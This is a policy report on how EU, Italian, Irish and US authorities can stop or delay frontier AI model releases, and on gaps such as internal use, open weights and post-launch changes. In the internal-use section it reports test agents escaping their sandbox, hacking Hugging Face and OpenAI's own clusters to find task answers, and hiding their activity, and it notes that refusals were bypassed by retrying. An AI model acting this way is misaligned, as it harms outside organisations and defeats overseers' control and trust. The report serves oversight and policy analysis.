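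| Alert by the scientific panel (Article 90) | Suspicion of a concrete risk at EU level | No deadline in the article |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate" | Normally at least 10 working days for the company to respond first |
| Interim measures | Urgent risk and an apparent breach | No minimum |
| Fine (Article 101) | Intentional or negligent breach | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings |

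Under *Article 91*, the Commission can ask for the documents the Act requires a provider to keep, or for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline.

If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*, with independent experts if it chooses, after consulting a board of member state representatives. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Office to demand the model's weights, access to the computers that host it and everything the company's own employees can see. The Office can also make the company switch off logs that would show what officials were testing. These rights are much stronger than those of CAISI or the British institute, but a thorough evaluation would still take weeks at least.

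A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a danger. *Article 90* requires the alert to state the facts and the panel's reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members and requires a majority of them to support an alert. The Commission may respond by using its other powers, but it doesn't have to, so an alert alone cannot stop a model. The panel may also struggle to discover a danger in time, because it has to ask the Commission to obtain information from a company, and a third of the panel must support that request.

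Article 93 contains the nearest equivalent to a stop order. It allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a risk found in an evaluation, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Withdrawal normally means stopping further supply, while recall also covers products that customers already have. The Act defines both terms only for AI systems, but they presumably mean the same for models.

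The Commission cannot switch off a model itself, but under Article 101 it can fine a provider that doesn't comply with a request. It doesn't have to evaluate a model before requesting a recall, because Article 93 requires an evaluation only before it requests risk mitigation. In practice the Commission would want an evaluation anyway, because it might have to defend the recall in court.

The Commission normally has to hear the company first. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, providers have the procedural rights in the EU's general market surveillance law, including at least 10 working days to respond before a measure takes effect, except in urgent cases. To restrict the hypothetical developer's model from 1 March, the Commission would therefore have to present its case by about 12 February.

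In an emergency, Article 5(3) of the 2026 implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find prima facie (at first sight) that the provider has broken the Act. Such an order could arrive almost as quickly as Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, but the Commission would have to identify an apparent breach, which Lutnick did not.

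This emergency power may be open to legal challenge because the Act's articles on models do not mention interim measures. The Commission created the power in a regulation based on two clauses that let it set out arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A company could argue that keeping a product off the market is more than a procedural arrangement. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, so the regulation only lets it act sooner. The company could take the dispute to the EU's General Court and ask it to suspend the order until it rules.

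The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the maximum would be €15 million at recent exchange rates, many times California's maximum per violation. A company with revenue of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. But a fine comes long after a launch. The Commission must give the company at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the company can ask to see the evidence. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and its investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

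These powers apply only to the EU market. If the Commission blocks the March launch, the developer can still release the model outside the EU, and a hacker there can use it against a European hospital. If the developer plans to publish the weights, a recall would come too late, so the Commission would have to issue an interim order before publication.

National data protection authorities have separate powers over AI services under a different law.

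### Whether the Commission can act before a launch

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. Article 92 doesn't expressly allow or prohibit this, and other parts of the Act support conflicting readings.

The main argument against applying these powers before release is Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as "product legislation" built around market events. He sees no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

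Some duties, however, make sense only before a launch. A company must notify the Commission as soon as it knows a model will pass the compute threshold, which may be before training starts, and Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and mitigate risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. This is only the Commission's opinion, and the Commission accepts in its *General FAQ* on its guidelines that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

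The answer probably depends on which power the Commission uses. It can fairly safely ask the invented developer in January whether it has notified the model and finished its framework, because those duties already apply. It is less clear that the Commission can demand to test the unreleased model, and the developer could cite Article 2(8) to resist. The powers to order withdrawal or recall make sense only once somebody has the model.

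The emergency power is the Commission's best option for stopping a launch, because preventing a model from being made available can naturally be read to include preventing its first supply. The Commission would still need an apparent breach. If the company never sent its notification in September, the breach is complete before the launch and easy to prove. The Commission also has a reasonable case if the company has announced a launch date but has plainly not assessed the hacking risk. Its case would be much harder to make if the company had assessed the risk and officials thought its safeguards were too weak, since they would have to show this within days from documents they had just received.

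The text therefore probably allows the Commission to block some launches, but it does not allow the Commission to make every provider wait for permission. No court has ruled on either point.

The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. On this reading, if an early version is already on sale in the EU, the model has been placed on the market, and the Commission can investigate a stronger version before its release. This may apply to many releases, and it could have mattered for Anthropic's two June models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. With Fable 5 on general sale, the Commission could argue that its powers also covered Mythos 5, even if no European customer had access to it.

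The Commission's powers are least certain over a model that a developer never supplies in the EU and uses only for its own work.

### The AI Office's record

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Soares cites an Agence Europe report that the requests went to more than 30 providers. The AI Office asked how companies protect their models, allow outside testing and monitor use after launch.

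The Commission toughened its language after the summer's incidents with AI agents. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

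In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the AI Office had started enforcing the rules. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

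It is slightly unclear how much of this was new. The requests Virkkunen described covered the same three subjects as in August: "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She may have been referring at least partly to the earlier questionnaire. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all.

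The Commission has also found an apparent violation. According to Soares, it admitted that OpenAI had not filed a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Code gives signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission evidently thinks this duty can cover incidents during testing. But OpenAI's failure to report predates the Commission's enforcement powers, which may complicate a fine.

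There is no public sign that by early December the Commission had evaluated a model under Article 92, requested a restriction or recall, or fined a provider. It had held these powers for only four months, so this is weak evidence of how willing it is to use them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, calls the information requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

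Staffing may limit enforcement more than willingness does. The unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. A unit of 36 can read model reports and send questions, but it would struggle to examine several frontier models at once, particularly in an autumn when Google alone released four models in seven weeks. The AI Office can hire outside experts, but the independence rules count against people who have worked for a provider in the past 12 months, who may know the models best.

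Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider facing a restriction can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and moved to another. This is a serious difficulty for a regulator that investigates one model at a time, because a frontier model may be obsolete before an ordinary investigation ends. The interim power is fast enough only if the AI Office already knows what is wrong.

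Having the right to test a model is different from testing it, as Europe's experience with Anthropic's Mythos models illustrates. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commission had met Anthropic several times but still had no access to Mythos Preview. A spokesperson said that once the enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, model access". Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has announced access since, though officials may have obtained it privately or decided that they did not need it.

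Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its launch, although no law entitled it to. The EU's AI Office could probably have demanded access to the model from August, but by then Fable 5 had been on sale in Europe for weeks. The Office would have a weaker claim to access if Anthropic gave a model only to partners outside the EU, as the company might do with its most dangerous models.

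## European data protection orders that have suspended AI services

National data protection authorities in the EU have been suspending AI services since 2023, while the European Commission has not yet used its power to take a model off the market. The authorities act under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A chatbot has to process what users type to answer them, so an order to stop processing Italian users' data in practice requires the company to stop offering the chatbot in Italy.

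### What an authority can order

Article 58 of the GDPR lets each data protection authority warn a company that its plans would probably break the law, order it to change its practices by a deadline, or ban processing temporarily or permanently. "Processing" means almost any use of personal data, including training a model on it, so an authority can act long before a release. It is less clear how early the Commission can use its powers under the AI Act.

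IAPP's *Cease processing orders under the GDPR* points out that a ban on data processing may affect a company at least as much as the GDPR's better-known fines, which can reach 4% of worldwide turnover.

Article 36 is the closest the GDPR comes to an approval step. If a company's assessment finds that its plans would leave a high risk to people's rights, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts. The authority normally has up to eight weeks to give advice, and can use its Article 58 powers if it objects to the plans. But the company writes the assessment, so it can avoid the consultation by concluding that its safeguards are good enough.

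When a company's data processing affects several EU countries, the data protection authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead. For many large technology companies this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Under Article 66 of the GDPR, another country's authority can still act alone in urgent cases, but only on its own territory and for at most three months. It can then ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, for a binding decision. In 2023 the Board used this procedure to extend a temporary Norwegian ban on some of Meta's personalised advertising to the whole European Economic Area. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it separately.

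The best-known interventions over AI took quite different legal forms, and only two of the five below were formal orders against a service.

| Case | What the authority did | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italian order, March 2023 | The service in Italy | Four weeks |
| Google's Bard | Irish questions, June 2023 | A planned EU launch | About a month |
| Meta | Irish talks with the company, June 2024 | Training on EU users' posts | Nearly a year |
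| X | Irish court application, August 2024 | Training on EU users' posts | Permanently, for the posts in dispute |
| DeepSeek | Italian order, January 2025 | The company's service in Italy | Still in force in March 2026 |

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023, Pasquale Stanzione, president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. ChatGPT had been public for almost four months, and a data breach on 20 March had drawn the authority's attention. Stanzione acted alone, under an internal rule for cases too urgent to wait for a board meeting. Sakimura, who published an annotated translation of the order, explains that such a measure lapses unless the board ratifies it within 30 days. The board ratified this order on 8 April.

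The Garante complained that OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected and seemed to have no legal basis for using those data to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about real people and had no age check, although OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and the company blocked access from Italy.

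To obey this order, OpenAI only had to know roughly where its users were. That made it easier to follow than the American order of June 2026 against Anthropic, which depended on users' nationality.

Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, objected the next day that the decision was hasty, thinly reasoned and blind to the fundamental questions that AI raises for the GDPR. That is a fair criticism of the first order, but the Garante soon became much more specific. After a video call with OpenAI's managers, it set out nine conditions in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), and promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met the first seven. The deadline for those was 30 April. OpenAI had to:

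- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data in training, and show new and returning users in Italy its privacy notice;
- let people object to the use of their data, and correct or erase false information about them;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest";
- ask users in Italy to confirm that they were adults.

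A plan for proper age verification and a public information campaign could follow later. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*). OpenAI had known exactly what it had to do for more than two weeks, and it could have challenged the decision in an ordinary court. Anthropic had neither advantage to the same degree in 2026. The conditions OpenAI faced were also fairly easy to meet. None concerned dangerous capabilities, and the age check relied on users telling the truth.

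The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that the order forced real changes to a widely used product, and the timing supports this. The article also says the wider European investigations of 2023 helped push OpenAI to set up in Europe. That is less certain, because OpenAI later told a court that it had formed its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order.

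ChatGPT was not the Garante's first target. In February 2023 it had issued a similar urgent order against Replika, a companion chatbot.

In late January 2025, as DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide, the Garante asked which personal data it collected and where it stored them. The Chinese companies behind the service replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante found this reply wholly inadequate and on 30 January (Chiara, 2025) blocked the processing of Italian users' data. The ban was still in force more than a year later, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

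Such an order can do little to stop the use of an open-weight model, as the DeepSeek case shows. The Garante's ban applied to the companies' own handling of Italian users' data, so it did not cover an Italian business that ran the published model on its own computers.

### The Rome judgment of 2026

No European data protection authority is publicly known to have suspended a frontier model in 2026. The main development that year was a ruling on which authority may act.

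In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million, mostly for its conduct around ChatGPT's launch. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. In February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, Ireland's regulator had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. The judge held that the Garante should then have sent the whole case to Ireland.

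The Garante had sent Ireland only the violations it considered continuing, and kept those that had ended before the Irish office gained its status. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. The distinction would also force a court to classify a violation before it knew which authority could investigate.

*Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), a critique of the ruling, objects that the judge never showed how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any recognised office there. If Ireland can't, no authority can punish that conduct. The critique adds that DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating, might escape fines by opening an EU office before those authorities decide.

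This is a serious problem for punishing past conduct, but a smaller one for stopping a service that is still running. Ongoing processing falls under the lead authority's powers, and the Rome judge expressly mentioned Article 66 as an exception for urgent cases. The judgment did not annul the 2023 ban. To suspend ChatGPT again, the Garante would have to justify the urgency under Article 66, accept the three-month limit, or persuade Ireland to act.

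### Ireland, Meta and X

The Irish regulator has relied more on negotiation. In June 2024, after what the Cross-Border Data Forum calls "intensive engagement", Meta agreed to pause its plan to train models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. Meta said the pause meant it couldn't launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the moment.

The regulator asked the European Data Protection Board how the GDPR applied to AI models, and the Board adopted an opinion in December. Meta resumed training in May 2025 with clearer notices, easier ways to object and measures to remove identifying details from the data. By then Meta AI had been available in Europe for about two months, so the launch depended less on the training than Meta had first suggested.

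X was less cooperative at first. In August 2024 the regulator applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to permanently stop using the disputed posts, and the case ended in September without a ruling on whether the training was lawful. The case limited the data X could use for training but did not stop it from releasing a model, and Grok stayed available in Europe throughout.

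According to the Board's opinion, an authority could go further in a serious case and order a company to erase a model it had trained on unlawfully processed data. No authority is publicly known to have done this to a frontier model. The Board also accepts that if a finished model contains no personal data, its later use can still be lawful even if its training was not.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission does most of its work on AI before anyone threatens to go to court. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, for finding significant risks before a product reaches the European market. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that the regulator discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies between 2021 and 2025.

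The arrangement resembles CAISI's voluntary testing in the United States, except that the Irish regulator can open an inquiry itself and ultimately order a company to stop.

### Launches that companies postponed

In June 2023, Google planned to open its chatbot Bard to EU users within days, but chose to postpone the launch because of questions from the Irish data protection regulator. The regulator had not received "any detailed briefing nor sight of a data protection impact assessment". CoinGeek's *Google Bard launch in EU blocked after Irish data watchdog opposition*, which relays a Politico report, calls this a block, but the regulator had issued no order. Google launched Bard in the EU in July after answering the questions.

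GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies. The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, with data protection the biggest regulatory cause. Models that handle images, audio or video were affected more than text models.

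*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) attributes the whole 11% to data protection rules, which goes further than the study does. The study's own attribution depends on public sources, and the explanation often comes from the companies. CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect American companies of slowing their launches to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. Both motives could affect the same decision, and outsiders have little chance of telling them apart.

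Competition rules have sometimes contributed to delays too. In 2024 Apple said it was holding back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms. The features had only just become available there when TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* was published in spring 2025.

The study found only one delay that kept Europeans from the best model available, a 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus on Anthropic's website. European developers could still use the model through its programming interface from the first day. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be the greater barrier to European access.

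### The March launch under the GDPR

Suppose the invented developer of the model that is good at hacking has an Irish subsidiary that counts as its main EU establishment. In January 2027 the Irish regulator could ask how the company collected Europeans' data for training, and whether it will train future models on what customers type. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the regulator could seek a suspension before 1 March. Italy's Garante could also act without the Irish regulator, but it would have to show urgency and could block the launch only in Italy.

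If the company has no such establishment, the Garante and every other national authority could each act alone. Appointing a representative under the AI Act would not change this, because a representative is not an establishment.

But the company could end a suspension by publishing notices and giving people a way to object, as OpenAI did in 2023. The model would then go on sale with its hacking ability unchanged. If the company had handled personal data lawfully, data protection authorities would have no grounds to intervene.

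An authority might argue that the model endangers personal data because criminals could use it to steal hospital records. This argument would probably fail, because the GDPR makes an organisation responsible for the data it handles itself. The hospital has to secure its own records and the thief breaks the law by taking them, but the developer neither handles the records nor takes part in the theft.

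An authority would find the argument no easier to make if the company published the weights, because the developer would no longer see what users type. Before 1 March, the authority would have to object to the training data or show that the weights contain personal data.

The Italian cases show that a European authority can take a popular AI service offline within days and that a major developer will comply. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if the Commission ordered a model off the whole EU market. OpenAI lost access to one country for four weeks and could return by changing its notices and settings. A developer shut out of 27 countries until it had made a model safe would have far more reason to fight the order in court.

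## Models that a check at release does not reach

Most powers over a frontier model take effect when a company offers it to customers, or shortly before. They do much less about a model that only its developer uses, one whose weights are already public, one made in another country, or one that becomes more dangerous after launch.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a model for months before customers get it. If the invented developer finishes training in November, its staff could use the model to write code and run experiments until the March launch. Kwon and Casper consider this work important because a model that helps design its successor shapes a later product before any regulator has seen that product.

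However, the best-documented harm of 2026 came from tests rather than everyday internal work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests it ran in July on several models with reduced safeguards. Most of the damage came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a check at release would not have covered it.

The agents had no authorised internet access and were stuck on very hard hacking tasks. They exploited flaws in a software installation tool, which let them get online and leave each other messages. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents then broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. In some cases they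 also tried to hide what they were doing, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026).

Meta and Anthropic had similar accidents, also during tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta told a model to hack a fictitious company, and the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. Meta said that Irregular, a contractor helping with the tests, had wrongly given the model internet access. Anthropic blamed the same mistake for three break-ins by its own models.

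The setting is less clear for the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June. Officials said this happened during a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), but that could describe a test, an employee's project or a customer's request. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached non-public files. The case shows that agents can harm outsiders, but it is weak evidence about internal use.

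Some evidence also comes from ordinary work. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR collected 24 incidents from public documents and judged that most occurred during real use. Thirteen came from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic never put that model on general sale, so any real use described there was probably by its own staff or early partners. The documents often give few details, so it is hard to tell how serious the incidents were.

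US federal law has no specific rules for the internal use of frontier models. California's law covers it lightly, and New York's will do the same from January. Both require a large developer's framework to address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also provide for a review before the company deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively". Companies send the state confidential summaries, but these need not include the underlying test results, and officials have no independent way to check the summaries.

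*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* treats it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but for general-purpose models it refers only to placing them on the market. Recital 97 partly closes this gap by treating a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal use, since a model needs tools and connections to do much work.

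The same recital also says that the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights, but that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company and the Commission could each cite the part that supports their position. Even if the Act applies, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to see mainly the company's framework and its reports of serious incidents, because the detailed model report is due only when a model goes on the market.

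One alternative is a check before internal use begins. Anthropic restricted its employees' use of its latest model in November, and some proposals would make developers wait before using a new model to help build the next one. The main weakness of such a check is that internal use may have no clear start, because a model can move gradually from experiments to work the company relies on. The check could also have come too late at OpenAI, where an agent left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, during a training run.

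A check before training would be early enough, but an inspector could examine only the plans for containing the model, because there would be no model to test yet. OpenAI's plans might well have passed, since they restricted the agents' internet access, but the agents found a way round the restriction.

### Weights that are already public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run copies of the model on their own machines. The developer cannot switch those copies off and may not know who has them.

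Safeguards that run on the developer's computers, such as monitoring and classifiers, disappear at the same time. A model's training to refuse dangerous requests stays in its weights, but users can often reverse it, as the UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

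A stop order could still make the developer shut down its hosted version and hold back later versions. If the law allowed, similar orders could require download sites and cloud companies in the same country to remove their copies. This would affect many ordinary users, because the largest open models are too big for a normal computer and most people use them through a host. Businesses would also avoid a model that their government had banned.

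It would be much less effective against criminals, who can keep a copy and rent the hardware. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a company's network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model's successor, GLM-5.3, hacked six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each in a controlled test. GLM-5.3 worked out the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users.

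Some developers wait a short time before publishing a model's weights, and an order to stop publication could still arrive in that time. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that date. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Both companies chose to wait, and another developer could publish its weights on the day it launches a model.

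When a developer means to keep a model private, the equivalent of a release check is securing the weights, because theft can have much the same effect as publication. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and tightened access to other models' weights. The main weakness of security here is that it can't stop a company from publishing its weights on purpose. It also now has to protect the weights from the company's own models, as well as from spies and dishonest employees.

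### Models from other countries

A country that stops a model's release gains time only until a developer elsewhere releases a comparable one. That developer would most likely be a Chinese company that publishes its weights. A ban like Italy's on DeepSeek's service would not affect copies that people run themselves.

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag depend on what they measure. For general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January. It also estimates that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

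The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 scores about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the same figure in October for the best open model. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It warned that this did not show whether open models would match the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

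Kimi K3 did not match the strongest models in the joint British and American tests. It never ran its own code on the target in 41 attempts at a browser component, while the strongest models succeeded in about 20. It completed the simulated network attack once in ten tries, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

Suppose an authority stops the invented developer's model on 1 March 2027, when no other model on sale can hack as well. If the current lag holds, a Chinese model with similar hacking ability would be free to download in September or October. Raschka's figure for general ability would put the date in early June instead. But if a competitor had been selling an equally capable model since December, the lag would run from December, and stopping this launch would gain less time.

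Six months could be valuable if defenders use the time to repair their systems. Access to the stopped model would help them most, because the model finds the flaws that attackers will later look for. An order that denies everyone access, as the June order against Anthropic did at first, keeps defenders from making full use of that time.

These estimates may slightly understate what a stop can achieve, because Chinese developers train partly on answers from American models. This practice, called distillation, is impossible if nobody outside the developer can use the model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) says that better protection against distillation helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which had been planned for November. The claim comes from an unnamed source, but it suggests that the lag depends partly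 on what American companies release and how well they guard it.

Governments could try to lengthen the lag by controlling computing power. The United States is well placed to do this, since Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of global AI computing power has gone there since 2022, compared with about 10% to China. On 19 November a US rule began requiring licences meant to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The release of GLM-5.5 could slip to early 2027 or later.

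The main weakness of chip controls is that developers can find ways to need fewer chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation could undercut the American restrictions, because it lets Chinese companies build on their rivals' abilities. Z.ai says that a new design lets its latest model, GLM-5.4, match models roughly three or four times its size. Chip controls also slow a company's harmless models along with its dangerous ones, and they cannot stop a model that has already finished training.

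### Changes after the check

The last gap is that a model can change after it has been checked. A developer can give it new tools, train it further, let it work on a task for longer or loosen its safeguards without launching anything that customers would recognise as a new model. The version that testers see may not be the final one either. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its deployment and later received a newer version.

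The effect of a longer running time is easy to overlook because the model stays the same. OpenAI found that the agents behind the Hugging Face incident mostly used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning, and that some tried riskier strategies the longer they reasoned. The British and American testers allowed Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each simulated network attack. An attacker could use more, so a test result holds only for roughly the number of tokens the testers allowed.

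Developers can weaken safeguards for commercial reasons. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June also flagged harmless programming requests more often, and a developer that loses customers over such mistakes has a reason to relax its filters. Relaxing them may be sensible, but the original test results would no longer describe what customers can do with the model.

Existing rules leave much of the judgement about whether a changed model needs a new report to the developer. Under the EU's Code of Practice, giving a model more tools or more computing power during use can require an updated model report, but the company decides whether the change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case. California and New York let each large developer write its own criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in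 January and adjusts every day in February. By March it may be substantially more capable, although no single change seemed important enough to report.

One alternative is to monitor a model for as long as people use it. OpenAI is spending much more on software that scans its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and in August the AI Office asked developers about monitoring after launch. Monitoring suits gradual changes better than a single test does, and the developer of a hosted model can act on the results.

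Its main weakness is that outsiders depend on the developer to notice a problem and tell them. An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the resulting disruption in early July did not grasp its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI also took months to disclose the Medicare breach. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand" (quoted by CTech).

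Monitoring would also depend on how the hypothetical developer releases its model. If it hosts the model, it can see when a customer connects new tools or runs an agent for days, but it can't see any of this if it publishes the weights.

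## Bills and proposals for a power to block releases

No US official has a legal power designed to stop a dangerous frontier model. In 2026, members of Congress proposed several such powers, Anthropic proposed its own, and a report for California's governor examined another. Most would authorize orders to stop a model rather than require approval before deployment.

None of these bills had become law by early December. The bills before the House will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them, but the committees would have to start again.

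### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a wider draft the two had circulated in June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill as the core of that draft without its sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

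The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and larger developers have more duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) defines a "large" developer as one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the law to a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous.

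The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit, much as Illinois will. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas California leaves their content to the company. The Attorney General could seek "an injunction ensuring compliance" with these duties, so a judge could stop a launch that broke the developer's own framework. It is much less certain that a judge could do this under California's law. State attorneys general who signed up to receive the federal reports could seek an injunction too.

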